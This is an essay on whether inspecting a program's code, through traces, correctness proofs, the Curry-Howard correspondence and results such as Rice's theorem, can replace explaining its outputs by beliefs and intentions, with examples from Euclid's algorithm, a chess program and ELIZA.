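# Whether inspecting a program can replace explaining its outputs by beliefs and intentions

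## The question and the terms it needs

People explain what a computer does in two ways. They can inspect its program, the text or set of numbers that determines what the machine does at each step, and work out how the output follows. Or they can treat the machine roughly as they treat one another and cite what it believes, wants, intends or understands. The second kind is a mental-state explanation, which philosophers also call an intentional explanation. Since the 1960s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether inspection can replace mental-state explanation, and they have relied heavily on a comparison with mathematics. A reader can check a proof without trusting its author or even knowing who wrote it. If programs are like proofs, perhaps a reader can also explain a program's output without asking what the machine thinks.

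The comparison has become harder to assess because programs have changed. A programmer in 1970 wrote instructions line by line. A trained neural network consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. The network still counts as a program because its weights and the code that runs them determine what the computer does, and anyone who has the file can read every number in it.

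### Euclid's algorithm and a chess program

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and go on in the same way until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer. For 252 and 105 the work runs as follows:

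- 252 = 2 × 105 + 42
- 105 = 2 × 42 + 21
- 42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21. Someone who inspects a program that implements this method can get a trace, a proof or an understanding of why the method works.

A trace is a record of one run of a program, state by state. Here it consists of the pairs (252, 105), (105, 42), (42, 21) and (21, 0), where each pair after the first follows from the previous one by a single division. The trace completely explains why this run gave 21, but it doesn't explain the answer of any other run, so explaining the answer for 391 and 299 would take a new trace.

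The proof establishes that the answer is right for every pair, including pairs nobody has tried. The expression *a* mod *b* means the remainder *r* when *a* is divided by *b*, so *a* = *qb* + *r* for some whole number *q*. The first step is to show that gcd(*a*, *b*) = gcd(*b*, *a* mod *b*). Any number that divides both *a* and *b* also divides *r*, which equals *a* − *qb*, and any number that divides both *b* and *r* also divides *a*, which equals *qb* + *r*. The two pairs therefore have the same common divisors, and so the same greatest one. Each remainder is smaller than the last and none is negative, so the process must reach 0, and the greatest common divisor of any positive number and 0 is that number.

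A reader can follow each of those lines and still not see why the method works. It is easier to see with a floor 252 units long and 105 wide, where the problem is to find the largest square tile that covers the floor exactly. Marking off two squares of side 105 leaves a strip 105 by 42. A tile that fits the whole floor must also fit the strip, so the problem has shrunk while the tile has stayed the same. Marking off two squares of side 42 leaves a strip 42 by 21, which two tiles of side 21 fill. Someone who sees this can rebuild the proof from memory. They can also tell that the method would never stop if the floor were as wide as the side of a square and as long as its diagonal, because no tile would fit both lengths.

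Proving a program correct can differ from understanding it, even when the program is very small. C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) proves that a program that divides by repeated subtraction, the step that Euclid's algorithm repeats, gives the right quotient and remainder if it stops. Hoare's rules gave no way to prove that it does stop. To divide 252 by 105, the program starts with remainder 252 and quotient 0. While the remainder is at least 105, the program subtracts 105 from it and adds 1 to the quotient, reaching 147 and 1, then 42 and 2. A reader who notices that 252 equals the remainder plus 105 times the quotient at every stage has more or less understood the program. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines to establish this equality, and he called the proof "excessively tedious". He still expected proofs to help explain "not only what is happening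 but why".

The trace, the proof and the picture of the floor explain the output 21 without referring to beliefs. Saying that the machine "knows" that 21 divides both numbers would add nothing to the explanation.

The other program plays chess. Even the designer of a rival program described it as thinking, in a remark that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, discusses the remark as a case in which nothing inside the program represents early queen moves.

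### Programs, algorithms and specifications

In everyday speech "program" and "algorithm" are near synonyms, but the argument about inspection depends on distinguishing them. An algorithm is the step-by-step method that a program carries out, and many different programs can share one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports that the term still has no agreed definition, and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's list of five features: finiteness, definiteness, input, output and effectiveness. Euclid's method has all five, because it always stops, each step is precise, it takes two numbers, it returns one, and a person could do each division with pencil and paper.

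A specification states precisely what a program is supposed to do, for instance "given two positive whole numbers, return the largest number that divides both", but not how to do it. A program that tries 105, then 104, and so on down to the first number that divides both 252 and 105 meets the same specification as Euclid's algorithm, but it needs 85 trials instead of three divisions. Someone reading the code could tell the two programs apart immediately, which would be impossible from their inputs and outputs alone.

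Specifications also define what counts as a right answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following the philosopher Raymond Turner, a specification has authority over the program, so when the two disagree, programmers change the program, whereas a scientist whose model disagrees with the thing modelled changes the model. But a specification comes from what some person wanted, and it may not match it. Checking it against the clients' intentions would require access to their mental states. However well inspection works, then, it still leaves a need to consider the intentions of the people who ordered the program.

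### The argument in four steps

The case for replacing mental-state explanation with inspection runs like this:

1. A reader can accept a proof by checking it, without appeal to its author's mind.
2. Programs are like proofs in this respect.
3. So a reader can accept a program's outputs, and explain them, by checking the program.
4. Outputs that a reader can explain in this way need no mental-state explanation.

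Every step of the argument looks harmless when applied to Euclid's algorithm. But step 3 makes two claims, one about accepting an output and one about explaining it, and the earlier steps concern only acceptance. Step 4 also assumes that having one explanation means needing no other. For example, a driver can explain a traffic jam by the positions and speeds of the cars and still want to know that everyone was heading for the stadium.

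Hoare gave a strong version of the idea behind steps 2 and 3. In his opening paragraph he held that all the properties of a program, and all the consequences of running it, can in principle be deduced from its text. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra probably comes closest to defending all of the last three steps. He compared programs to proofs in 1961 and, according to *An analogy between computer programs and mathematical proofs*, still stood by the analogy twenty years later. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983) he described a well-designed mathematical theory as the nearest older analogue of well-designed software, and complained about colleagues who described their programs as always "wanting to do things" and "knowing things".

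In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), Dijkstra argued that a programmer who asks what a program wants begins to picture it running, and then has to reason through one possible run after another, of which there are hopelessly many. He preferred to reason by proof, treating the program text as a formal object and ignoring that a machine could execute it. A programmer who works this way can publish intricate algorithms with full confidence without ever testing them. This is a good reason for programmers to avoid mental vocabulary when they design software. It is much less help to someone facing a finished program that nobody designed by proof, such as the chess program and nearly every program since.

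### Accepting, explaining and asking about minds

Checking a proof gives its reader warrant for believing its conclusion. Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable for a person to accept a claim, whether or not the person can say what that is. Someone who remembers from school that Euclid's method works has warrant for using it, even after forgetting the proof. Warrant is a priori when it comes from reasoning or understanding alone, and empirical when it comes from observation. The proof above gives its reader a priori warrant for believing that the method never fails. Someone who has run the program on ten thousand pairs and checked every answer has good empirical warrant for the same belief, but the program could still fail on the next pair.

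A priori warrant may depend on experience to supply concepts without ceasing to be a priori. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must have seen red to have the idea of it, but needs no further observation to know that red is a colour. The claim that this particular computer printed 21 because it carried out the method correctly is more troublesome, because it is about a physical object, and chips can fail. Hoare wrote that even if the program, compiler and hardware design were all proved correct, the reliability of the electronics would still limit a user's confidence.

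Whether inspection justifies accepting an output is a different question from whether it explains the output, and a mathematical result from July 2026 shows how different the two can be. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the Jacobian conjecture as a claim about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of *n* complex numbers into another such list using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around any point. The conjecture was that every such map has an inverse, another polynomial map that sends each output back to its input. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Stephen Smale put the conjecture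 on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century.

Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude Fable, found a map in three variables that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. A reader can confirm this by calculating that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends different points to the same place. An inverse could not send one output back to two inputs, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false. A formal version, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, has passed the proof checker Isabelle, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules. It also extends the result to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, which does not change the determinant. It does not cover the two-dimensional conjecture. None of these checks depends on how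 Fable arrived at the map.

The calculations fully justify the result, but they do not explain how a map can behave so well around every point and still send different points to the same point. The "digestion" appeared one day after the announcement, and its title suggests that mathematicians did not yet fully understand the result. The calculations also do not explain why Fable produced this map rather than another, which is a question about the program, not about polynomials. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) calls such results "verified but rootless". It argues that when people could confirm a result only by reading it, they came to understand it as a by-product of checking, whereas an exact mechanical checker confirms a result without producing that understanding. The difference between justifying and explaining is hard to see in Euclid's algorithm because the same few lines of text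 do both.

One can also explain something without justifying it. When a program gives a wrong answer, a programmer may trace it to a mistake in one line of code. The mistake explains the answer but gives nobody a reason to believe it.

Whether the machine has mental states at all is a third question, and the four steps do not settle it even if they are all sound. Similarly, a reader can check a proof while ignoring the hopes, hunches and beliefs of the mathematician who wrote it, but this does not show that the mathematician had none. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if a mechanical make-up were enough to rule out agency in a computer, it would also rule out agency in people, who consist of cells that have no minds.

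Philosophers disagree about how closely the existence of beliefs depends on their usefulness in explanation. List reports that Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On that view, showing that mental-state explanations of a system are not useful would be strong evidence that it has no mental states. List expects many readers to find this view too dependent on the interpreter. Chandler contrasts Dennett's position with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who took beliefs to be internal states that carry content and help to cause behaviour. If Fodor is right, inspecting a program is a way of looking for beliefs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses a similar hope for mechanistic interpretability, which is research into which computations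 inside a trained network produce its behaviour. The hope is that researchers might learn a system's goals and plans by examining its internal processes. Inspection would then provide a mental-state explanation rather than replace it.

### Where the argument came under strain

Work between 1936 and 1969 gave the likeness between programs and proofs (step 2) a mathematical basis and also began to qualify it. From 1966 to 1991, philosophers and AI researchers debated step 4, arguing about whether people who could read a program's code still had any use for talk of its beliefs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computation too long for anyone to read through. The dispute that followed lasted through the 1980s. It concerned whether checking a computer's work resembles checking a proof at all, and it raised the question of what "checking" means in step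 1.

Work on trust and testimony from 1993 onwards returned to step 1 and to transferability, the power of a proof to convince a competent reader by its steps alone. Since 2001, the hardest challenge to the explanatory half of step 3 has been opacity. A process is opaque to a person who cannot survey or grasp its relevant steps or principles. Since 2023, researchers looking inside trained networks have tested both that half and step 4 experimentally. Proof checkers give reason to doubt the other half of step 3, that a person must inspect a program before accepting its output.

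## How far programs are like proofs (1936–1969)

The second step of the argument, that programs are like proofs, relies on two results from mathematical logic that people often cite for more than they establish. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing analysed what people do when they calculate by rule, and his analysis implies that a reader can check each step of any program without insight. In notes circulated in 1969, the American logician William Howard described an exact correspondence between proofs in certain logics and programs in certain languages.

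### A clerk with pencil and paper

When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* reports that many thousands of them worked in business, government and research. Much of their work followed what logicians call an effective method, a finite list of exact instructions that gives the right result in a finite number of steps if a person follows it without error. The person needs only pencil and paper, and no insight or ingenuity. Long division and Euclid's algorithm are both effective methods.

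Turing (1936) asked what a clerk can do during a calculation. The clerk writes symbols in squares, which can be on a single strip, or tape, instead of a sheet of paper. The clerk can use only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol, or looks at squares a limited distance away. The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind", and Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter.

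A machine can then take over the work. It has one internal setting for each of the clerk's states of mind, and a table of rules such as "in setting 4, if the square shows 1, write 0 and go to setting 2". This is a Turing machine, and the table is its program. To check a step, a reader looks up the rule for the current setting and symbol and sees whether the machine obeyed it. Someone with no idea what the calculation is for can do this. The point carries over to ordinary software, since other programs also break down into steps of this simple kind, including the additions and multiplications of a neural network. (Whether a physical chip really carries out the steps is a separate matter.)

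Turing also gave a version that does not use states of mind. A clerk can always stop, "go away and forget all about it", and resume later if he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing supposed that the clerk does only one step at each sitting, so each note must explain how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the tape together determine the rest of the calculation. Turing called the note a more physical and definite counterpart of the state of mind.

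This looks like a small success for the fourth step of the argument, because a written text now explains everything that a mental state explained before. The replacement works because the clerk is following rules, and his state of mind serves only to select the next operation. The account never included his boredom, his hopes or his understanding of what the sum is for.

If each step follows by rule from the one before, a complete record of a program's run looks very much like a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Saul Kripke holds that a calculation is a deduction with the instructions as premises. For example, if a program puts 2 in a storage location *r* and then adds 3 to whatever *r* contains, it follows logically that *r* ends up containing 5. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich likewise say in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2008) that the record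 of a program's run on input *x* with output *y* can serve as a proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *f* is the function that the program computes. The trace of Euclid's algorithm on 252 and 105, for instance, is a proof that their greatest common divisor is 21.

But the record proves only what the program does. If the programmer had typed a wrong instruction, the record would prove equally well that the program returns the wrong number. The likeness to a proof isn't limited to computers either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that one can write up the successful execution of any string of instructions as a deduction, even instructions that no computer could carry out.

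Checking without insight can also take far too long. A truth table tests whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case by trying each combination of true and false for its parts. A child could learn to fill one in, but a formula with 30 parts needs more than a billion rows.

### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves open

The American logician Alonzo Church had defined calculability shortly before Turing, using the lambda calculus, a compact notation for functions. The two definitions cover exactly the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions anyone can calculate by an effective method. Almost all logicians accept it, partly because every other attempt to define an effective method exactly has led to the same functions. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was convinced only after seeing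 Turing's analysis of the clerk. Turing thought any argument for the thesis must ultimately rely on intuition, although Kripke and others have since argued that it can be proved mathematically.

A function, in this sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Euclid's algorithm and the slow program that counts down from 105 compute the same function, so the thesis applies equally to both and cannot help explain how either reached 21. The thesis also covers only what a person can do by rote, not what every conceivable machine can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before. It would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step took, and could calculate functions that no Turing machine can. The thesis doesn't rule out such a machine, though nobody knows how to build one.

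Philosophers of mind have often drawn larger conclusions. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007), Piccinini replies that this is plainly false, because mathematicians can define systematic functions that no Turing machine computes. He uses the philosopher Jack Copeland's term "Church–Turing fallacy" for inferring from the thesis, or from a related result, that computation explains the mind. Anyone applying the thesis to a brain must first show on other grounds that the brain is computing something.

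Piccinini also considers the bolder principle that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any physical system does. He argues that a genuinely random process would refute it. Even if some version were true, it would apply to brains only because it applies to every physical system, so it could not identify what is special about thinking.

His reasoning also applies to a machine that is known to run a program. The chess program from the 1970s that seemed fond of moving its queen early computes a function that a Turing machine could compute. But that fact doesn't explain any of its moves, or settle whether talking about what the program thinks is a good explanation, a bad one or a convenient shorthand.

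### The Curry-Howard correspondence

Howard's result is a more literal version of the claim that programs are like proofs. It concerns languages in which every expression has a type, a label for the kind of data involved. A program that takes a number and returns a word has the type "number → word".

According to Wadler's *Propositions as Types*, the American logician Haskell Curry observed in 1934 that if the arrow in a function's type is read as "implies", the type of any function in the theory he was studying becomes a provable statement. For example, one function takes an item *x* and returns a second function, which ignores its input and always returns *x*. The first function's type is A → (B → A), which reads "if A, then if B, then A". The logician Ansten Klev describes the 1934 paper as only a hint and credits the proof to a book that Curry published with Robert Feys in 1958.

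Howard (1969), in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, extended the match from "implies" to "and", "or" and much of arithmetic. He wrote that Curry had supplied half of his motivation. The other half came from William Tait, who had discovered in 1965 that simplifying a proof corresponds closely to evaluating an expression in the lambda calculus. Howard's notes passed from hand to hand as photocopies and did not appear in print until 1980. The main matches of what people now call the Curry-Howard correspondence are these:

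| In logic | In programming |
|---|---|
| A statement | A type |
| A proof of the statement | A program of that type |
| A implies B | A function from A to B |
| A and B | A pair, with one item of type A and one of type B |
| A or B | An item of type A or of type B, with a tag to show which |
| For every number *x*, some statement about *x* | A function whose output type depends on the number it receives |
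| Simplifying a proof | Running a program |
| Checking a proof | Checking types |

The tag in the row for "or" reflects the logic that Howard used. In intuitionistic logic, a proof of "A or B" must show which of the two holds, so one can't assume "A or not A" without proving it. Most mathematicians do assume it, and the computer scientist Tim Griffin extended the correspondence to their logic only about two decades after Howard's notes.

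For example, a program that takes a pair and swaps its two items matches a proof of "A and B implies B and A". Wadler works through the same example with A and B exchanged.

| Step | The proof | The program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume "A and B". | Take an input *z*, a pair of type A × B. |
| 2 | From the assumption, conclude B. | Take second(*z*), which has type B. |
| 3 | From the assumption, conclude A. | Take first(*z*), which has type A. |
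| 4 | Put these together to get "B and A". | Form the pair (second(*z*), first(*z*)), of type B × A. |
| 5 | Conclude, without the assumption, that A and B implies B and A. | Form the function that turns *z* into (second(*z*), first(*z*)), of type (A × B) → (B × A). |

A type checker goes down the right-hand column and tests each line against a rule without running the program, just as a proof checker would go down the middle column. If a programmer had written (first(*z*), second(*z*)) at step 4, the pair would have type A × B, and the checker would reject the type claimed at step 5.

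Running the program also has a counterpart in logic, which is simplifying a proof. Let A be the type of numbers and B the type of words, and give the program the pair (7, "tea"). Substituting the pair for *z* gives (second(7, "tea"), first(7, "tea")), which evaluates to ("tea", 7). In the logic, someone who has a proof of A and a proof of B combines them into a proof of "A and B", then applies the implication to get "B and A". This is a detour, because they could have combined the two proofs in the other order from the start. Logicians have rules for removing such detours, and each removal matches one step of the run.

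So a program in these languages is a proof written in a different notation, and a reader who checks the program's types has checked the proof. The argument about inspection depends on what the proof establishes.

### A proof of the type, not of the right answer

Suppose now that both items in the pair are numbers. The swapping program then takes a pair of numbers to a pair of numbers, as do the program that returns its input unchanged and the one that returns the first number twice. All three are correct proofs of "A and A implies A and A". Any of them is enough to show that the statement holds, but only the swapping program is of use to someone who wants the numbers swapped.

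The same thing happens with more useful programs. A program that sorts a list has the type "list → list", and so does the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Checking the type of a supposed sorting program guarantees that it returns a list, but the list might still be in the wrong order.

Programmers can close the gap by using a richer type that expresses the whole specification. For sorting, the specification is "for every list *x* there is a list *y* that is sorted and is a rearrangement of *x*". Without the second condition, a program that always returned the empty list would satisfy the specification. A program of the richer type returns *y* together with a proof that *y* meets both conditions.

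At the end of his notes, Howard sketched the necessary idea for statements about numbers. He proposed treating a proof of "there is a *y* such that …" as a pair of a particular *y* and a proof that this *y* fits the description. Given such a pair for every *x*, one can discard the proofs, and the values of *y* that remain give a function that meets the specification. He noted that this took him outside the formal system he had started from.

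The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf built a theory around types of this sort. *A Theory of Types* (Martin-Löf, 1971) gives the example of the statement that 971 is not prime. To prove it, one would need two whole numbers greater than 1 and a calculation showing that their product is 971. But 971 is prime, so the statement is false and, like any false statement, corresponds to a type that no program can have. The type for 969 does have members, among them the numbers 17 and 57 with the multiplication that yields 969.

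Programs are most like proofs when their types are this rich. Reading the program's text establishes that every output will meet the specification. This is also practical on a large scale. Wadler mentions CompCert, a C compiler whose makers proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq. But somebody has to write the proof. An ordinary sorting program, even one that sorts every list perfectly, does not have the richer type, because it returns a list and no proof. Under the correspondence, it is a proof only of "list implies list".

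Hoare's method, from the same year as Howard's notes, relates programs to proofs differently. His proof that a program divides correctly is separate from the program, which is not itself a proof. Either way, the assurance comes from extra reasoning that a person or another machine has to supply, and nobody supplied it for the chess program.

### Programs that run for ever

The correspondence also fails for languages that allow unrestricted recursion, in which a program may call itself in any way. Suppose a program named "loop" is declared to take an input of type A and return an output of type B, and its only instruction for finding loop(*x*) is to find loop(*x*). A type checker accepts this program whatever A and B are, because it checks the instruction on the assumption that "loop" has the declared type, and on that assumption the instruction produces something of type B. Read as a proof,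 the program amounts to "A implies B, because A implies B", which would prove even "1 = 1 implies 0 = 1". Every type in such a language has a program, so the existence of a program of some type is no evidence for the matching statement.

Church ran into a related problem. According to Wadler, Church first designed the lambda calculus as a notation for logic, but his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser found that the logic led to contradictions. These came from expressions that apply to themselves. Church introduced types to forbid such expressions, and in his typed version every calculation ends. That makes the logic consistent, but the language can no longer express every function that a Turing machine can compute. Adding unrestricted recursion would let it express them all, but it could then no longer serve as a logic.

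Some recursion is harmless. Howard allowed programs that work out the result for a number from the result for the number before it, down to 0. This corresponds to mathematical induction, the rule that a statement holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and if, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Euclid's algorithm is similarly safe because its remainders keep shrinking. Most everyday programming languages don't require recursion to end, so a successful type check can guarantee at most that any output a program produces will be of the right kind. Hoare's proof of the division program also left open whether the program would finish.

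### When two programs share an algorithm

People who explain an output by inspecting a program usually name the algorithm it used, such as Euclid's algorithm or merge sort, rather than quote the program's text. These explanations assume that one can tell which algorithm a program carries out. If programs are proofs, one might hope to use logic to decide this, by saying that two programs share an algorithm when they are the same proof.

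Blass and colleagues argue that this hope fails, as does every other attempt to draw a precise line. They consider two versions of Euclid's algorithm. One divides and keeps the remainder. The other, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 252 and 105, the first takes three divisions and the second takes five subtractions. The subtracting version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned to divide could carry it out. That is a reason to call them different, but most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm".

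The answer also depends on why someone is asking. A programmer with a small device may need to distinguish two programs because one uses much more memory. A mathematician who wants to extend the method from numbers to polynomials cares only about the underlying idea.

Their most awkward example is how Blass sorts his students' exams. He divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by inspection, and then merges the stacks in pairs. Making the stacks slightly larger or smaller hardly seems to change the algorithm. But with one exam per stack it is the algorithm called mergesort, and with the whole class in one stack it is insertion sort. If each small change leaves the algorithm the same, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same, which few people would accept. So "same algorithm" doesn't behave like a precise relation of sameness, in which A must match C whenever A matches B and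 B matches C.

The Curry-Howard correspondence doesn't settle when two programs express the same algorithm, because logicians have no good account of when two proofs are the same. Existing accounts treat two formal proofs as the same if they differ only in the names of variables or in detours like the one in the swapping example. Mathematicians would count proofs as the same despite much larger rearrangements. Blass and colleagues call these accounts "too fine" when applied to programs, because they equate two algorithms only for trivial reasons. We could instead call two programs the same when the records of their runs are equivalent proofs for every input, but that also requires a good account of when two proofs are the same.

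This argument rests on examples, not a theorem, and many cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. Almost anyone would call Euclid's algorithm and counting down from 105 different methods. But one example gives reason to doubt that a program's text settles every case. On a Turing machine that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm can become the same program. A reader could check every step and still be unable to say which version the programmer had in mind. There may be no further fact about the machine to find, since "it divides" and "it subtracts" describe the same steps at different levels of detail.

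### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A reader who knows what each instruction does may still be unable to predict what the whole program will do. The basic case is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input.

If some program H could always determine whether a program would stop, given its text and input, a programmer could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program *p*, D uses H to check whether *p* would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". So when D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's output is that D would stop, and stops if H's output is that it would not. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

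Turing knew a similar argument but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". In his own proof, a machine works through a list of all programs and copies one digit from the output of each program that passes a test. When the machine reaches its own program, it has to copy a digit it has not yet worked out, so it gets stuck. He concluded that no general method can determine whether a machine will ever print the symbol 0.

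Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the difficulty affects every interesting question about behaviour. Take the question of whether a program computes squares, returning *n* × *n* for every whole number *n*. Suppose that a general method could answer it. To find out whether some program *a* stops on input *i*, write a new program *t* that does the following with any number *n*:

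1. Run *a* on *i* and ignore the result.
2. Return *n* × *n*.

If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* always reaches the second line and computes squares. If *a* runs for ever, *t* never returns anything. So *t* computes squares exactly when *a* stops on *i*, and the method for recognising squaring programs would solve the halting problem. No method can solve the halting problem, so the supposed method cannot exist.

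The same argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the argument can be run on the opposite property.) We can then replace the second line with a program *b* that has the property. The new program behaves just like *b* if *a* stops on *i*, and otherwise never returns anything. A method for detecting the property would again solve the halting problem.

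Rice proved that using only languages in which every program stops, such as Church's typed calculus, does not in general avoid this problem. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs program *a* on input *i* for *n* steps, and returns 0 if *a* has stopped by then and 1 if it has not. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever returns 0 means deciding whether *a* ever stops on *i*. Such questions have a general answer only in considerably weaker languages.

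Rice's theorem rules out any method that accepts every program, always finishes, and always gives the right answer about a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a multiplication or passes a type check. It also allows for tools that sometimes answer "don't know", or that reject some good programs to be sure of catching all the bad ones. Most importantly, it is compatible with proofs about particular programs, such as the proof that Euclid's algorithm always finds the greatest common divisor. Rice himself remarked that special methods will of course exist for particular functions.

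Rice's theorem also does not apply to a program that has a fixed, finite range of inputs and always stops. A neural network that sorts black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels into categories is one example. In principle, one could answer any question about its outputs by trying every image. There are about 10²³⁶ images, too many to try in practice, but this is a different obstacle from the one Rice found.

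The theorem limits Hoare's claim that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The claim holds for any run that finishes, because the record of the run is itself the deduction. But no fixed set of axioms and rules that yields no false conclusions lets a reader prove, for every program that runs for ever, that it never stops. With such a set, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while a second machine listed every possible proof, and waiting until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that it never would. Turing used reasoning of this kind in 1936 about provable formulas.

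Rice's theorem would also apply to a procedure that predicted behaviour from a program's supposed beliefs and goals, if people could follow the procedure by rote and it had to be right about every program. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer explaining programs by their beliefs. People who talk about what a chess program wants are aiming only for a prediction that is usually right and takes seconds to make, and inspection may aim for that too.

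## Talk of beliefs about programs whose code is known (1966–1991)

The fourth step of the argument is that nobody needs to explain a program's outputs by beliefs or wants if a reader can explain them by inspecting the program. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966), which described one of the first chatbots, gave an early version of this idea. Weizenbaum wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, it "stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures". The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from a shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA.

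### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA ran on a mainframe computer at MIT, and people conversed with it through a typewriter. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. If someone types "It seems that you hate me", the program does the following:

1. It looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, from left to right, and finds "you".
2. It tries the sentence patterns stored with "you". One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this pattern and splits into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
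3. It follows a recipe stored with the pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part of the sentence. It prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

None of this depends on what "hate" means. If the user had typed "It seems that you glorp me", the program would have printed "What makes you think I glorp you".

One reply in Weizenbaum's sample conversation looks much more perceptive, but it was saved from an earlier sentence. Early on, the user mentions a boyfriend who insisted on the visit. Later, when prompted for what else comes to mind, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". A therapist who said this would seem to have noticed something about the boyfriend. ELIZA printed it because "Bullies" contains no keyword, and in that case the program prints either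 a stock remark or something it has saved from an earlier sentence. Any other input without a keyword would have produced the same question.

ELIZA's code completely explains this reply. A mental-state explanation would be unnecessary and misleading, because anyone who thought ELIZA had recognised the boyfriend as a bully would expect it to pursue the subject, which it had no means of doing.

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the knowledge and insight the speaker credits to the listener.

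### Whether explaining a chatbot changes people's minds

Weizenbaum had also predicted that the magic "crumbles away" once people understand a program, but his own experience soon counted against this. In his 1976 book, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he wrote that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reports that other users also kept their sense of intimacy after he explained that ELIZA understood nothing, a reaction he called "delusional thinking".

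That may be too harsh, at least on the secretary. People want privacy when they write in a diary, even though they don't believe it is listening. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns against confusing a belief that a chatbot is conscious with a mere willingness to say so, because the same words can express either.

Recent experiments have tested the prediction on larger groups, using modern chatbots. Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023), in *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, showed 914 people three text conversations between a user, Casey, and a partner, Neo. Some participants thought Neo was human. The rest knew it was a chatbot, and about half of these first read an explanation of how it worked, including how it had learned which words typically appear together. The explanation raised people's ratings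 of their own understanding from about 15 to 16.7 out of 20. It had no detectable effect on how much agency they saw in Neo, which the researchers measured with statements such as "It seems like Neo has opinions". Average agreement was 3.25 out of 4 without the explanation, and 3.21 or 3.33 with it, depending on how the researchers had introduced Neo. Readers of the explanation also rated Neo as slightly more socially intelligent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

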